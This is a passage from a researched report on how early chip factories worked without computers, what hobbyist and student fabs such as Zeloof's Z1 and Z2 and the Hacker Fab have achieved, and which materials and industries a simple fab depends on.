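The yields don't settle the question. If half the 6502s on a wafer worked, the formula gives about 3.5 fatal defects per square centimetre, almost the same as for the calculator chip with projection printing (3.4). Mensch said that Motorola's head of process engineering waited a long time for a wafer with ten good chips. A wafer held about 140 of the original 6800s, so ten good ones would mean about 9 defects per square centimetre, close to the calculator chip with contact printing (9.5). Either Mensch was remembering a 6502 yield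 from after the switch to projection printing, or ink and generous spacing reduced defects about as much as Perkin-Elmer's projection printers did. The second possibility would be good news for a simple fab, but the evidence for it is only Mensch's memory of a round number.

### Rooms, people and money

Workers in the 1960s could wear street clothes because transistors and wires were much larger than typical dust, according to the Computer History Museum's *Wafer fabrication area*. That can only be part of the explanation, since dust was ruining masks and chips at the time. Factories probably accepted the losses as long as their chips were small.

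Intel's *Bunny Suit History in Semiconductor Manufacturing* describes how the company's clothing rules tightened. When Intel started in 1968, employees wore their own clothes, and managers reprimanded a few for keeping pizzas warm on the diffusion furnaces. By 1971, when Intel released the 4004, its second fab required smocks. Employees took them home to wash, which added lint, and some cut off the sleeves or embroidered them. Intel introduced full coveralls at its third fab in 1973, but they became standard across the company only by 1980.

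In 1969 Intel had 106 employees, who worked in a former office building of about 30,000 square feet (2,800 square metres). For a time the building housed the company's manufacturing, design and management, according to The Chip Letter's *The First Intel Fab*, so the number of people making chips must have been well below 106. Building a fab was also quick. Intel broke ground for its third in late 1972 and was processing wafers there in April 1973, according to eLivermore's *Livermore History*.

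The $4 million for a factory is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it is consistent with the value of MOS Technology. Commodore, a calculator company, bought the whole firm in 1976, including its factory and the 6502, and Sachs quotes a press report that valued it at around $12 million. Better equipment soon pushed costs up. Ten Micraligns at the 1974 price would have taken a quarter of a $4 million budget. None of these figures includes the damage from leaked chemicals. Solvents from Intel's first site and its neighbours contaminated the groundwater, and The Chip Letter quotes the US Environmental Protection Agency as expecting the clean-up to take many more decades.

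The factories always depended on outside suppliers, though the first ones built much of their own equipment. In an oral history from the Computer History Museum (2013), a veteran of Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory, which opened in 1955, recalled that the laboratory could buy tube furnaces and vacuum chambers for depositing thin films. But the furnaces heated unevenly along their length, and the staff had to build much of the other equipment, including a distilled-water supply made from five-gallon jars. Specialist suppliers then took over more of this work. Monsanto sold silicon, and Kodak sold photoresist. Applied Materials, now a major equipment maker, started with a panel for handling silane, according to Semiconductor Digest. By the mid-1970s, Perkin-Elmer was the largest equipment supplier, according to the Chip History Center.

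### How far they ran without computers

GM-e's mask shop of 1964 used no computer at any stage. This matters for anyone starting from nothing, because a factory that needed computers might first need chips to build them. Intel still relied heavily on checking by eye for the 4004. Masatoshi Shima, an engineer from the Japanese calculator company that had ordered the chip, spent months at Intel helping to check the logic, the layout and the Rubylith. Faggin, who led the design, also had to build the machines that tested the chips on the wafer, according to EEJournal.

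Checking by hand could work for chips of this size. While still at Motorola, Mensch designed an interface chip with 1,000 to 1,500 transistors. Motorola had no program that could compare a layout with its circuit diagram, so he checked the layout himself five times. The chip worked first time, which a manager had told him no chip had ever done. He did use a computer program extensively to simulate the circuits.

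MOS Technology had less computing power. Its engineers designed most of the 6502 in pencil, and Peddle remembered them hanging the layout on the office walls and colouring in the entire chip to check it. He said they did no simulation, but Sachs reports that Mensch simulated parts of the chip, up to about 100 components at a time.

The company also had a drafting system made by Calma. It ran on a minicomputer with 16K of memory and a 5-megabyte disk, and an operator traced the drawings into it. The system stored the shapes, repeated those that occurred many times and guided the knife that cut the Rubylith. People still peeled off the film by hand, at what the engineers called "peeling parties".

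That minicomputer contained only very simple chips. Sachs describes machines of this type as circuit boards full of standard logic chips, such as the 7400 series, each holding a few gates or registers. Even with contact printing, 75 per cent of these chips worked. Chipmaking can therefore begin without existing chips, because a factory with no computer can make simple gates, engineers can build a minicomputer from thousands of them, and they can use the minicomputer to help design a processor.

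On the factory floor, work stayed manual even longer. Operators lined up mask and wafer by eye until 1977, when Canon released the first automatic aligner. Before that, yield depended on the workers' skill, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. The Chip History Center's *An Intel Wafer Fab Cleanroom Circa 1980* describes operators who moved wafers with vacuum wands, lifted them out of chemical baths and pushed racks of them into furnaces at over 1,000 °C. IBM started planning a fully automated line in 1970. The Chip History Center's *Equipment is going to get expensive* reports a talk in which Intel's Will Kauffman described a vision of near-total automation.

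These factories could run without computers because people did the aligning, checking, retouching and carrying. A factory without people would need machines for those jobs, and the machines would need chips to control them. A machine economy could therefore follow the historical route from no chips to microprocessors only if it started with a stock of chips made by someone else.

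## What have home-built and student-built fabs made?

Hobbyists and students have repeated the early stages of this history with tools they built, repaired or bought second-hand. Their best transistors are comparable to those in the first microprocessors. But they seem to have put at most 100 transistors on one chip, and the largest home-made chip that anyone has shown working as a circuit has six.

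### From a kiln to the Z1

Jeri Ellsworth, a self-taught American chip designer, showed that one person could make a working silicon transistor at home. Baichtal's *How to Make a Homebrew NMOS Transistor* lists what she used: a kiln, a vinyl cutter, a bottled dopant, stain remover and a wafer from eBay. By March 2010 she had a working inverter. *Jeri Makes Integrated Circuits* (2010), a post on the electronics site Hackaday, says the process took her two years to figure out. She wired her logic gates by hand with conductive epoxy. Hand wiring works for a few transistors, but a chip needs photolithography, which makes all the wires at once.

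Sam Zeloof started from Ellsworth's videos. He began collecting equipment in October 2016 and had his first transistors the next year. Zeloof recounts in *IC Design Tools* that dust easily shorted thin gate oxides in a garage, so he made the oxide about 75 nm thick and accepted a higher threshold voltage. He also made a depletion transistor, which worked better than the ordinary ones. That fits the early history of NMOS, whose transistors were hard to turn off.

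He bought most of his equipment cheaply on eBay, according to Hackaday's *Of Roach Killer and Rust Remover* (2018), and built the rest. A rewound microwave-oven transformer supplied the 800 amperes that evaporated metal in his vacuum chamber. He made a balance for weighing dopants from a panel meter. For lithography, he converted a digital projector to shine each layer's pattern through a microscope lens onto the photoresist, so he needed no physical masks.

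In 2018, while still at school, he finished the Z1, which he describes as the first home-made chip patterned by lithography. It has six transistors, arranged as two three-transistor amplifiers. He used a metal-gate PMOS process with four mask patterns, much like the industrial process of 1964. A full run took 66 steps and about twelve hours.

The Z1's gates were about 175 µm long, although the same chip carried test lines as narrow as 2 µm. Poor alignment forced Zeloof to make the gates overlap the sources generously, which slowed the chip. Wired as a ring of three inverters, it oscillated at about 5 kHz. A signal has to go round the ring twice per cycle, so each inverter took about 33 microseconds to switch, whereas the Intel 4004 completed an entire clock cycle in 1.4 microseconds.

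Quality varied widely, even between chips Zeloof made on the same day. The output of some chips jumped randomly by hundreds of millivolts. The gate oxide was decent. A 25 nm film withstood 21.7 V, or 0.87 V per nanometre, compared with slightly more than 1 V per nanometre for good oxide. Zeloof put the yield at up to 80 per cent for features this large. By July 2019 he had shortened the aluminium gates to less than 5 µm.

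### The Z2

Zeloof's second chip, the Z2 of 2021, has 100 n-channel transistors with 10 µm polysilicon gates. He called the process "gate first", because the wafers he bought already carried the gate oxide and 300 nm of polysilicon. In outline it goes like this:

1. Etch windows through the polysilicon and oxide where the sources and drains will go.
2. Diffuse phosphorus into the silicon through the windows. The polysilicon blocks it everywhere else.
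3. Remove the remaining polysilicon except for the strips between the windows, which become the gates. This takes the extra mask.
4. Cover the chip with photoresist, open contact holes in it, and bake it at about 250 °C. The hardened film, about 1 µm thick, stays on the chip as the insulator under the wiring.
5. Deposit metal and pattern it into wires and contact pads.

The gates are self-aligned because one mask defines both the source and drain windows, and the strip left between them is the gate. A misplaced second mask therefore does not shift the gate's edges relative to the doped regions. Using photoresist as the insulator also saves a deposition step and an etching step, though Zeloof would have preferred silicon dioxide.

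The transistors turned out well. Their threshold is 1.1 V, so they can run on the 2.5 V or 3.3 V supplies of ordinary electronics, whereas his metal-gate transistors needed more than 10 V and one or two 9 V batteries. With 2.5 V across it, a transistor that is off leaks 932 picoamperes, so 2,300 idle transistors would leak a negligible 2 microamperes or so in total. A transistor carries 4.3 million times as much current when on as when off (its on/off ratio), which implies an on current of about 4 milliamperes. Room light raises the leakage about a hundredfold, so a finished chip would need an opaque package.

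Zeloof attributes the lower threshold to the polysilicon gate, but that can't be the main reason, because in the Texas Instruments figures for PMOS, changing the gate material moved the threshold by only 0.9 V. The gate oxide also went from as much as 75 nm to 10 nm, which reduces the effect of trapped charge about sevenfold. He also switched from p-channel transistors, where that charge raises the threshold, to n-channel ones, where it lowers it. He concluded that impure chemicals and home-made equipment can produce really good transistors without a clean room, though the gate oxide in his transistors came from a factory.

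The Z2 is a test of the fabrication process and doesn't compute anything. Zeloof drew its layout in Photoshop and kept it as simple as possible. The transistors sit in a ten-by-ten grid, where each column shares one gate connection and each row is a chain of ten transistors in series. This arrangement left room for contact pads large enough to probe. With a load added, each row would act as a ten-input NAND gate, but all ten rows would receive the same inputs and give the same output.

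Zeloof's chip has 100 transistors, but many accounts overstate the number. Tom's Hardware's *DIY Silicon* reports "1200 transistors on a single chip", which would be more than half as many as in a 4004. Zeloof had written that he had made 1,200 transistors on the same piece of silicon, meaning the total for several chips side by side. Hackaday reported at the time that he had made twelve chips, which at 100 transistors each comes to 1,200. His page now lists 15 chips and 1,500 transistors.

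### How far the Z2 is from a processor

Zeloof reported at least one perfect chip among those 15. If exactly one was perfect, every transistor had the same chance p of working, and failures were independent, then p¹⁰⁰ = 1/15, so p = 97.3 per cent. At that rate, a processor that needed all of its 2,300 transistors would work about once in 10²⁷ attempts. For 10 per cent of these processors to work, p would have to be 99.9 per cent, which means one failure in 1,000 transistors instead of one in 37.

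One in 15 may well be too low, since Zeloof found testing tedious and gave the figure as a minimum. But even if half of his chips had been perfect, only about one processor in eight million would work.

The assumption that defects are independent makes a far bigger difference to the forecast. Zeloof's failures clustered, with about 20 dead transistors on each of at least two chips. The formula for yield under strong clustering is 1/(1 + AD), where AD is the average number of defects per chip. By that formula, a yield of one in 15 means an average of 14 defects per Z2. A processor with 23 times as many transistors, each taking up the same area, would average 322 defects, and one in 323 would work.

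| | Independent failures | Strong clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Working processors at the Z2's yield | 1 in 10²⁷ | 1 in 323 |
| Share of Z2s that must be perfect for a 10% processor yield | 90% | 72% |

Fifteen chips are too few to show which column is closer to the truth. In both cases, though, a home-built fab would have to raise its yield of perfect 100-transistor chips from one in 15 to at least seven in ten before a processor became a reasonable project. Anyone with such a fab could measure its progress by making a few dozen more Z2s and counting the perfect ones.

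The Z2 also had a much higher defect density than industrial chips. It measures 2.4 mm², so under the independent formula it had about 110 fatal defects per square centimetre. Calculator chips made with contact printing in the mid-1970s had about 9.5.

Small chips are more likely to work. If 97.3 per cent of transistors work, 92 per cent of three-transistor gates like those in the Apollo Guidance Computer would work too, and making about 4,350 gates would yield enough working ones for one computer. No one has tried this with a home-built fab.

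### The Hacker Fab

Zeloof made his chips alone, with equipment that nobody else had. The Hacker Fab, which began at Carnegie Mellon University in 2023, is an attempt to make a fab like his that others can copy. Bourcart and Hakim (2025) present it in *Hacker Fab* as a way to train chip engineers and an open-source hardware project, with instructions that other institutions can follow to start their own chapters.

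Its best-documented tool is a lithography stepper based on early prototypes by Zeloof. Gonzalez, Bourcart and colleagues (2025), in *A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication*, describe how to build it for about $3,000. In the version of their paper from September 2026, a projector chip covered in tiny tilting mirrors forms an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels in violet light. A microscope lens shrinks the image to 1.04 by 0.58 mm, so each pixel covers about half a micrometre of silicon. The finest detail that the lens could resolve in theory is

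0.61 × wavelength / numerical aperture = 0.61 × 410 nm / 0.25 ≈ 1 µm

and the students have achieved 2 µm in practice. The cheapest comparable commercial machine in the paper resolves 1 µm and costs at least $100,000.

Alignment is the weaker point. The paper's abstract gives the precision as sub-micron, but its results give an alignment accuracy of 5 µm. This is partly because the stage is more repeatable than accurate. When the students repeated a movement, the stage stopped within a few tenths of a micrometre of the same place, but it typically travelled a few per cent more or less than commanded. For moves of 50 µm or longer, the error ranged from 2 to 9 per cent. Because the error repeats, software could in principle correct it, though the students have not tested this. For now the stepper relies on a camera and an image-recognition model to find alignment marks, and the model found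 about 85 per cent of them in tests.

Five micrometres is still accurate enough for useful work. Texas Instruments engineers allowed about that much overlap in 1972 in case an aluminium gate was misplaced. The Carnegie Mellon students have used the stepper to make hundreds of devices, including NMOS transistors with gates as short as 5 µm, half the length of the 4004's. Groups at the University of Waterloo and the University of California, Irvine have built copies of the machine.

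Each exposure takes 8 seconds. Covering a square centimetre, the largest sample that fits, takes about 166 exposures, or 22 minutes per layer, not counting moving and focusing. A process with five patterned layers would need almost two hours of exposure per square centimetre. The Micralign of 1974 swept a whole wafer in 10 to 12 seconds, which for a three-inch wafer is roughly 5,000 times faster per unit of area. However, it needed a set of masks for every design, while the students can change designs by loading a new image.

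The small exposure field limits circuit size more than the speed does. At the transistor density of the 6502, one field would hold about 140 transistors. A much larger circuit has to be stitched together from several exposures, and every later layer has to line up with all of them. The stepper can already stitch a single layer automatically, but Gonzalez and colleagues list automatic stitching across several layers as unfinished and say they will build CMOS "eventually". Their published measurements are of single transistors, and they report no yield or logic circuit.

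Other groups are mostly at an earlier stage. The Waterloo Hacker Fab aims to make NMOS chips with 10 µm gates in 24 hours. Backlist's *IIT Bombay undergrads are building a semiconductor fab from scratch*, a brief listing, says that three students in India were close to their first complete transistor after ten months of work. Copying Zeloof's simplest chip, the Z1, is also a large undertaking. *Zeloof Z1 process* (q3k, 2025), a maker group's public task list, shows 36 other items that the Z1 depends on, from a tube furnace to running water, though some are alternatives to each other. By June 2025 the group had completed three: an electron microscope, its water cooling and a 3D printer.

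### Memory cells from a garden shed

The most active home fab of 2026 belongs to a YouTuber who calls himself Dr. Semiconductor. Unlike Zeloof, he started by building a clean room, lining a garden shed with epoxy-coated drywall and blowing filtered air down through it. According to Thubron's *DIY chip lab turns backyard shed into Class 100 cleanroom*, he measured about 40 particles per cubic foot, below the Class 100 limit of 100. The shed also holds a plasma etcher, a vacuum furnace and a microscope-based lithography machine that he says can pattern features smaller than a micrometre.

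In April he showed a five-by-four array of dynamic memory cells (20 bits), each with one transistor and one capacitor. Hackaday's *Making RAM At Home In Your Own Semiconductor Fab* (2026) reports that he doped the silicon with a liquid spun onto its surface because an ion implanter would have been too bulky and expensive. He claims to be the first to make such memory at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *Enthusiast builds his own RAM in garden shed cleanroom*.

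The cells store charge only briefly. TechEBlog's *DIY Homemade RAM Computer Dr. Semiconductor* reports that a capacitor charged to 3 V kept its charge for around 2 milliseconds, while Particle.news' *YouTuber Fabs Working DRAM Cells in Backyard Cleanroom* gives 4 milliseconds, compared with about 64 for commercial memory. A controller would therefore have to rewrite every cell up to 500 times a second, which is easy for 20 cells.

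The published dimensions are less trustworthy. Tom's Hardware gives a capacitance of 12 picofarads per cell, and TechEBlog describes cells one micrometre across, but at least one of these figures must be wrong. With a 10 nm oxide, a 12-picofarad capacitor would be nearly 60 µm on each side, and no usable oxide is thin enough to fit that capacitance into a square micrometre.

Dr. Semiconductor tested the cells by placing probes on individual structures. He has shown that a cell can hold a bit, but the reports describe no test in which the array stored and returned 20 bits together. Storing and reading back the bits together would need circuits to select a row, sense the tiny charges and write them back, and he has not said whether he will make these circuits himself.

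### The largest home-made circuit

Which chip holds the record depends on whether the transistors have to do something together.

| Maker | Year | What was on the chip | What worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsworth | 2010 | An inverter, wired by hand | The inverter |
| Zeloof, Z1 | 2018 | 6 transistors | Amplifiers and a three-stage oscillator |
| Zeloof, Z2 | 2021 | 100 transistors in a grid | Every transistor on at least one chip |
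| Dr. Semiconductor | 2026 | 20 memory cells | Cells probed one at a time |
| Hacker Fab | 2026 | NMOS transistors | Single transistors |

The Z2 appears to be the largest of these chips by number of working transistors, but the Z1, which amplified signals and oscillated, still leads by function. A larger circuit may exist in some video or student report, but recent coverage gives no sign of one. *Improvised Electronics, Part 2* (Maddison, October 2026), a magazine survey, says hobbyists can make "even simple integrated circuits" at home. *Making LEDs In The Home Fab* (Beckendorf, August 2026) calls most amateur semiconductors more demonstrations than workable chips. It reports Dr. Semiconductor's latest success, a home-made LED, which is a single diode.

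A microprocessor from the YouTube channel Breaking Taps is a possible exception. But *You Can Make A Microprocessor That's All Your Own* (List, 2026) introduces it alongside Tiny Tapeout, a service that puts hobbyists' designs on factory-made chips, so an amateur probably designed the processor and a commercial fab probably made it.

Between 2018 and 2021, Zeloof went from six transistors on a chip to 100. That record for home-made chips has stood for the five years since. At his earlier pace, the count would have passed 1,600 in 2024 and would be well beyond the 4004's by now. The record has probably lasted partly because the people best placed to break it have worked on other things: the Hacker Fab on tools that others can copy, and Zeloof on Atomic Semi, the chipmaking company he founded with the chip designer Jim Keller. The pause is therefore weak evidence that 100 transistors is near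 the limit for a home-built fab. But without a larger home-made chip, the claim that such a fab could make a processor still rests on what factories did in 1971, with trained staff and many more wafers to practise on.

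## How much industry stands behind a simple fab?

Zeloof and the Hacker Fab students built their own tools, but they used factory-made parts and materials. A fab that had to supply itself would also need the mines, furnaces and chemical plants that produce them. Most of the processes involved are old and work on a small scale, but there are many of them, and a few must produce extremely pure materials even for transistors as large as those of 1971.

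### What the home-built fabs buy

Zeloof lists nine chemicals for his second chip, the Z2. Three are water, alcohol and acetone. These are the other six, along with the wafer itself:

| Purchase | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer with gate oxide and polysilicon | Starting material | Factory wafers on eBay |
| Photoresist | Patterning | Contacts in industry or universities |
| Potassium hydroxide, 2% | Developing the photoresist | Online marketplaces |
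| Hydrofluoric acid, 1% | Etching oxide | Rust-stain remover |
| Nitric acid | Etching polysilicon | Shops or online marketplaces |
| Phosphoric acid | Etching metal | Amazon |
| Phosphorus solution | Doping | A commercial dopant brand |

The bought wafers saved time, and their factory oxide apparently also removed one of Zeloof's main causes of failure. On the Z1, where he grew the gate oxide himself, the typical fault was a leaky or shorted gate. On the Z2, which used the factory oxide, it was a source or drain shorted to the silicon below.

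The Z1 is the better guide to what it takes to start from bare silicon. Zeloof dipped the wafers in dilute hydrofluoric acid, put them through three hot baths (sulphuric acid with hydrogen peroxide, ammonia with peroxide, and hydrochloric acid with peroxide), then dipped them in hydrofluoric acid again. He also used a laser cutter to score the wafers, a factory-made ceramic disk as a boron source, and a donated machine to attach wires to the finished chip.

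The Hacker Fab's lithography stepper depends on much more advanced products. Gonzalez and colleagues built it around a Texas Instruments projector kit with three specialised chips: an array of tiny mirrors, a display controller and a power chip. They replaced the kit's blue LED with a near-ultraviolet one, bought separately. The stepper also has a camera sensor, a microcontroller, position sensors on the motors and a microscope lens, and a personal computer runs its software. The mirror chip has about two million mirrors with a memory cell under each, so it holds at least 20,000 times as many transistors as a Z2. The projector accounts for about $1,000 of the stepper's $3,000 and has often been out of stock. The substitute the students suggest requires changes to the optics.

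A simple fab can do without advanced chips more easily than it can do without the materials. General Micro-electronics cut its masks by hand in 1964 with no computer. Gonzalez and colleagues cite a contact printer that other researchers built for about $12,000 in materials. It needs masks but no mirror chip, and it resolves 1 to 2 µm.

### Why large transistors still need purity

Large features protect a chip from much of the dust that would ruin a modern one, but not from dissolved impurities. The worst of these for a MOS transistor is sodium, which is in sweat, tap water and ordinary glass. In the gate oxide sodium forms positive ions, and these drift through the oxide when the chip is warm and under voltage. They shift the transistor's threshold voltage by

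(x/t) × qN/C

where N is the number of ions per unit area, q the charge of one ion, C the oxide capacitance per unit area, t the oxide's thickness and x the distance between the ions and the gate electrode.

The gate's length and width don't appear in the formula. A 10 µm transistor is exactly as sensitive to sodium as a 1 µm transistor with the same oxide. In practice it is often more sensitive, because older processes used thicker oxides, which have a lower capacitance. With all the ions at the silicon surface (x = t), the shifts are:

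| Gate oxide | 10¹¹ ions per cm² | 10¹² ions per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nm (Z2) | 0.05 V | 0.5 V |
| 75 nm (Zeloof's early transistors) | 0.35 V | 3.5 V |
| 120 nm (PMOS of about 1970) | 0.56 V | 5.6 V |

A shift of 3.5 V would leave the transistors of a 5 V NMOS circuit permanently on. On a 50 mm wafer like those Zeloof used for the Z1, 10¹² ions per square centimetre amount to 0.75 nanograms of sodium. A grain of table salt weighing 0.06 milligrams contains enough sodium for about 30,000 such wafers.

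Rinse water is an obvious source of sodium. If a 10 µm film of tap water containing 20 milligrams of sodium per litre dries on the wafer, it leaves about 5 × 10¹⁴ sodium ions per square centimetre, 500 times the amount in the last column. Not all of them would enter the oxide, but the water has to be distilled or deionised first.

PMOS (p-channel) transistors are less vulnerable to mobile ions because their negative gate voltage pulls the ions towards the gate, where they have little effect. In an n-channel transistor, the positive gate voltage pushes them towards the silicon, where they have their full effect. Zeloof gives this as a reason why PMOS suits fabrication in a garage. He also suggests adding a few per cent of hydrochloric acid to the water that supplies steam for the oxidation, because chlorine traps the ions. Even so, he had to apply about −8 V to the wafer to offset trapped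 charge and crystal defects.

Covering the oxide with the gate early further protects it. The developer Zeloof used for the Z2 contains potassium, whose ions can also drift through oxide, but polysilicon already covered the gate oxide when the developer touched the wafer. Someone who grew the oxide at home would have to be more careful.

Metals such as iron, copper and gold do less damage to simple logic. They create sites in the silicon where electrons and holes can form, so transistors that are off leak more. The Z2's transistors leak about 1 nanoampere each. If contamination raised that a thousandfold, to 1 microampere, the leakage would still be only a sixteenth of the current supplied by the load in a typical NMOS gate, so the gate would work. Dynamic memory would be affected far more, because its cells would lose their charge sooner.

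### Wafers

Silicon starts as quartz, which is silicon dioxide. An electric arc furnace heats it with carbon to around 2,000 °C, and the carbon carries off the oxygen:

SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO

The product, metallurgical silicon, is about 99 per cent pure, which is good enough for aluminium alloys but not for transistors. The wafers that Zeloof used for the Z1 had a resistivity of 1 to 10 ohm-centimetres, which corresponds to one phosphorus atom for every 10 million to 100 million silicon atoms. Metallurgical silicon typically contains tens of boron atoms per million, hundreds or thousands of times the concentration of phosphorus deliberately added to those wafers.

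A designer can accept a more heavily doped wafer, but only within limits, because doping raises the threshold voltage. In the threshold formula from Carr and Mize's 1972 textbook, the dopant atoms contribute 0.48 V, and this contribution grows with the square root of their concentration. Ten times as much dopant raises it to 1.5 V, and a hundred times as much raises it to 4.8 V, at which point the chip needs a much higher supply voltage.

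Growing a crystal removes some impurities, because most metals tend to stay in the molten silicon. The crystal takes up iron at only about a hundred-thousandth of its concentration in the melt, but boron at about 80 per cent. Reducing boron a hundredfold this way would take about 20 rounds of melting and freezing (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01), even if one kept only the purest part of each crystal.

Chemistry does the job better. Hydrogen chloride gas turns ground silicon into trichlorosilane, a liquid that boils at 32 °C. The corresponding boron compound boils at about 13 °C and the phosphorus compound at about 76 °C, so distillation separates them. Hydrogen then turns the clean vapour back into silicon on rods heated to about 1,100 °C:

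SiHCl₃ + H₂ → Si + 3HCl

The last major step is to melt this silicon in a fused-quartz crucible at just over 1,400 °C, dip in a small seed crystal, and slowly pull the seed out while turning it. The melt freezes onto the seed and continues its crystal pattern. A diamond saw cuts the resulting rod into slices, which then need polishing.

The industry had developed all these steps by the 1950s and still uses them, so a return to 1960s methods would save little. A simple fab could use smaller crystals and tolerate more defects and less perfect polishing, but it would still need chlorine, hydrogen, argon, clean graphite, fused quartz and good temperature control.

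East Germany's first chip institute had trouble even with the end of this chain. *Werner Hartmann und der Aufbau der Mikroelektronikindustrie in der DDR* (Augustine, 2003) reports that the responsible state company could not keep silicon pure enough while processing it. The institute's director, Werner Hartmann, overrode his superiors' resistance and had the institute make its own wafers from crystals others had grown.

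A simple fab at least needs very little silicon. A 50 mm wafer weighs about 1.5 grams, so a thousand of them take only a few kilograms, even after sawing losses. Wafers also keep for decades, and the 25 large ones that Zeloof bought for $45 have room for about 300,000 Z2 chips. A fab could therefore run on a stockpile for a long time, whereas making its own wafers would require a complete chemical plant, however small.

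### Photoresist

Photoresist was the one major chemical that Zeloof could not find in shops or on open marketplaces. Modern resist can cost $8,000 or more per gallon, or about $2 per millilitre, according to Zeloof's *DIY Photoresist*. A small wafer needs only about a millilitre per layer, so the price is a minor problem compared with suppliers' refusal to ship to private addresses.

He spent about two weeks trying to make poly(vinyl cinnamate), an early resist that Bell Labs and Kodak developed together. It consists of long chains with a light-sensitive group on each link. *A Negative Photoresist* (2017) describes how, under ultraviolet light, the double bonds of two neighbouring groups open and join in a ring of four carbon atoms. If the groups belong to different chains, the ring ties the chains together. Once there is roughly one tie per chain, the film becomes a network that the developer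 can't dissolve.

Short chains need a far larger share of their links to react before the film stops dissolving, so chain length determines how much light the resist needs. Darling's lecture notes for an engineering course give a molecular weight of around 100,000 for a photoresist resin, which for poly(vinyl cinnamate) is about 570 links.

Zeloof tried three routes. The cheapest was to attach cinnamon-like compounds to poly(vinyl alcohol), a common plastic. Kodak's patent calls for a reactive ingredient, such as cinnamoyl chloride, that he didn't have, so he tried cinnamic acid, cinnamaldehyde, cinnamon bark oil and cinnamyl alcohol instead. The first three gave films that needed about an hour of exposure, roughly 100 times as long as the real resist. The exposed and unexposed areas then dissolved at the same rate, which made the films useless even in a slow fab, where an hour's exposure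 might be acceptable. Cinnamyl alcohol did slightly better.

For the second route he bought vinyl cinnamate and joined its molecules into chains with the hardener from a fibreglass repair kit. This made a thick yellow liquid that dried to a solid with about the right melting point and solubility. It produced patterns as sharp as those from his third route, in which he bought ready-made poly(vinyl cinnamate) and dissolved it. Both ingredients came from suppliers that require at least a business address.

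Even the purchased polymer gave patterns too poorly defined for making chips, so synthesis is only part of the problem. The resist also needs a solvent that spreads evenly, and it must be finely filtered because stray particles leave comet-shaped streaks as the wafer spins.

On the other hand, the film from the purchased polymer survived 2 per cent hydrofluoric acid, and the Z2 process uses only 1 per cent. A still older resist, gelatin with a dichromate salt, withstood about 1 per cent, according to Zeloof. That might be just enough for a 10 nm gate oxide, which etches quickly, but it would be a poor choice for the Z1, whose oxide was 500 to 800 nm thick. Dichromated gelatin also spoils even in the dark. Poly(vinyl cinnamate) does not, so a fab could make a large batch and store it.

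Kodak's early resist could replace the modern one at 10 µm, since factories once used it. Making it from raw materials takes an organic chemical industry that can produce poly(vinyl alcohol), cinnamic acid and a chlorinating agent. Acrylic plastic is easier to get, and Zeloof notes that it works as a resist for electron beams. Hobbyists are beginning to experiment with it. *Lab Notes for the DIY Spin Coater Build* (q3k, rob and colleagues, 2026) describes spinning acrylic dissolved in acetone onto test pieces. The amounts of acrylic and acetone were unknown, and some of the acrylic had not dissolved.

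### Acids and dopants

Chemical plants make hydrofluoric acid by heating fluorspar, a calcium fluoride mineral, with sulphuric acid. Chemists have known the reaction since the eighteenth century, so making the acid does not depend on a modern method.

A simple fab would use very little hydrogen fluoride. Dissolving 600 nm of oxide from an entire 50 mm wafer consumes about 5 milligrams. Actual use is much higher because the wafer has to sit in a bath, but a few litres of dilute acid can etch many wafers. Zeloof mixed 50 millilitres of rust remover with 20 to 30 grams of ammonium fluoride, which controls the etch rate and keeps the resist from lifting. The mixture removed 600 nm in 20 minutes at room temperature. Plasma etching avoids the liquid acid, but the gases Zeloof lists for it also contain fluorine, so the fab would still depend on fluorspar.

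The dopants are even easier to obtain. Zeloof extracted boric acid from an insecticide and bought pure phosphoric acid online. Industry makes boric acid from borate minerals and phosphoric acid from phosphate rock, usually by treating them with sulphuric acid. Doping a whole 50 mm wafer with 10¹⁶ atoms per square centimetre, a heavy dose used for sources and drains, takes only 10 micrograms of phosphorus.

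Chipmakers already used liquid and solid sources of this kind in the 1960s, and these sources remain adequate at 10 µm. The main risk is impurities, since a household product can contain sodium or other metals and each batch may differ. Zeloof's transistors show that household chemicals can work, but not that they would work reliably for thousands of wafers.

### Pumps and furnace tubes

Aluminium for the wires has to evaporate in a good vacuum. At a hundred-millionth of atmospheric pressure, air molecules travel several metres between collisions, so the metal atoms reach the wafer in straight lines. Some gas still gets into the film. If the film grows by 5 nm per second, about one gas molecule hits the wafer for every ten aluminium atoms. At 100 times that pressure, about ten gas molecules would hit it for every aluminium atom.

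Zeloof saw both effects. His evaporated aluminium had twice the resistivity of pure metal, which is harmless in a small chip. He attributes the increase to oxygen and other gases. When he had earlier tried sputtering, a method that knocks atoms off a metal plate, too much oxygen turned his titanium and copper films into oxides that did not conduct.

Two old types of pump are enough for the vacuum. An oil-sealed rotary pump removes most of the air. A diffusion pump then boils oil and directs the vapour downwards in jets that sweep the remaining gas towards the rotary pump. The diffusion pump has no moving parts, and a workshop that can weld steel without leaks can build one. A 10 µm process doesn't need modern turbomolecular pumps, which are cleaner but have blades that spin tens of thousands of times a minute on precision bearings.

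Electric heating wire can keep the furnace at an even temperature of about 1,100 °C. The furnace tube is harder to make, because ordinary glass would soften and its sodium would spread into the wafers. Factories in the 1960s used fused quartz tubes, as factories do today. Making them requires melting very pure quartz at around 2,000 °C and shaping it while hot. No older substitute is obviously better, but a small fab would need few tubes, and each would last for many runs.

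Much of the plant behind these inputs would exist in any industrial economy, because sulphuric acid, chlorine, steel, aluminium and electric furnaces all have larger uses elsewhere. The specialised inputs are fewer: distilled trichlorosilane, crystal pulling, photoresist, fused quartz and very clean water. A simple fab needs small amounts of each, but production stops if any one is missing.

### East Germany's first chips

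East Germany tested much of this chain in practice. It had about 16 million people, a strong optical industry and limited access to Western technology. Augustine's history of its early chip industry draws largely on Hartmann's memoirs, checked against state and company files. Hartmann wrote them to explain his unexpected dismissal in 1974, so his judgements of his superiors need some caution.

His institute in Dresden began work in October 1961. By the end of 1964 it had only 210 employees, and builders were still converting its premises, a former air force site. It started developing chips in 1966 and made its first in the laboratory in October 1967. By then the electronics minister had shown the institute a box of Texas Instruments' SN74 logic chips and told it to copy them. The institute finished a four-input gate in March 1968 and three types from the SN74 family over the next year and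 a half.

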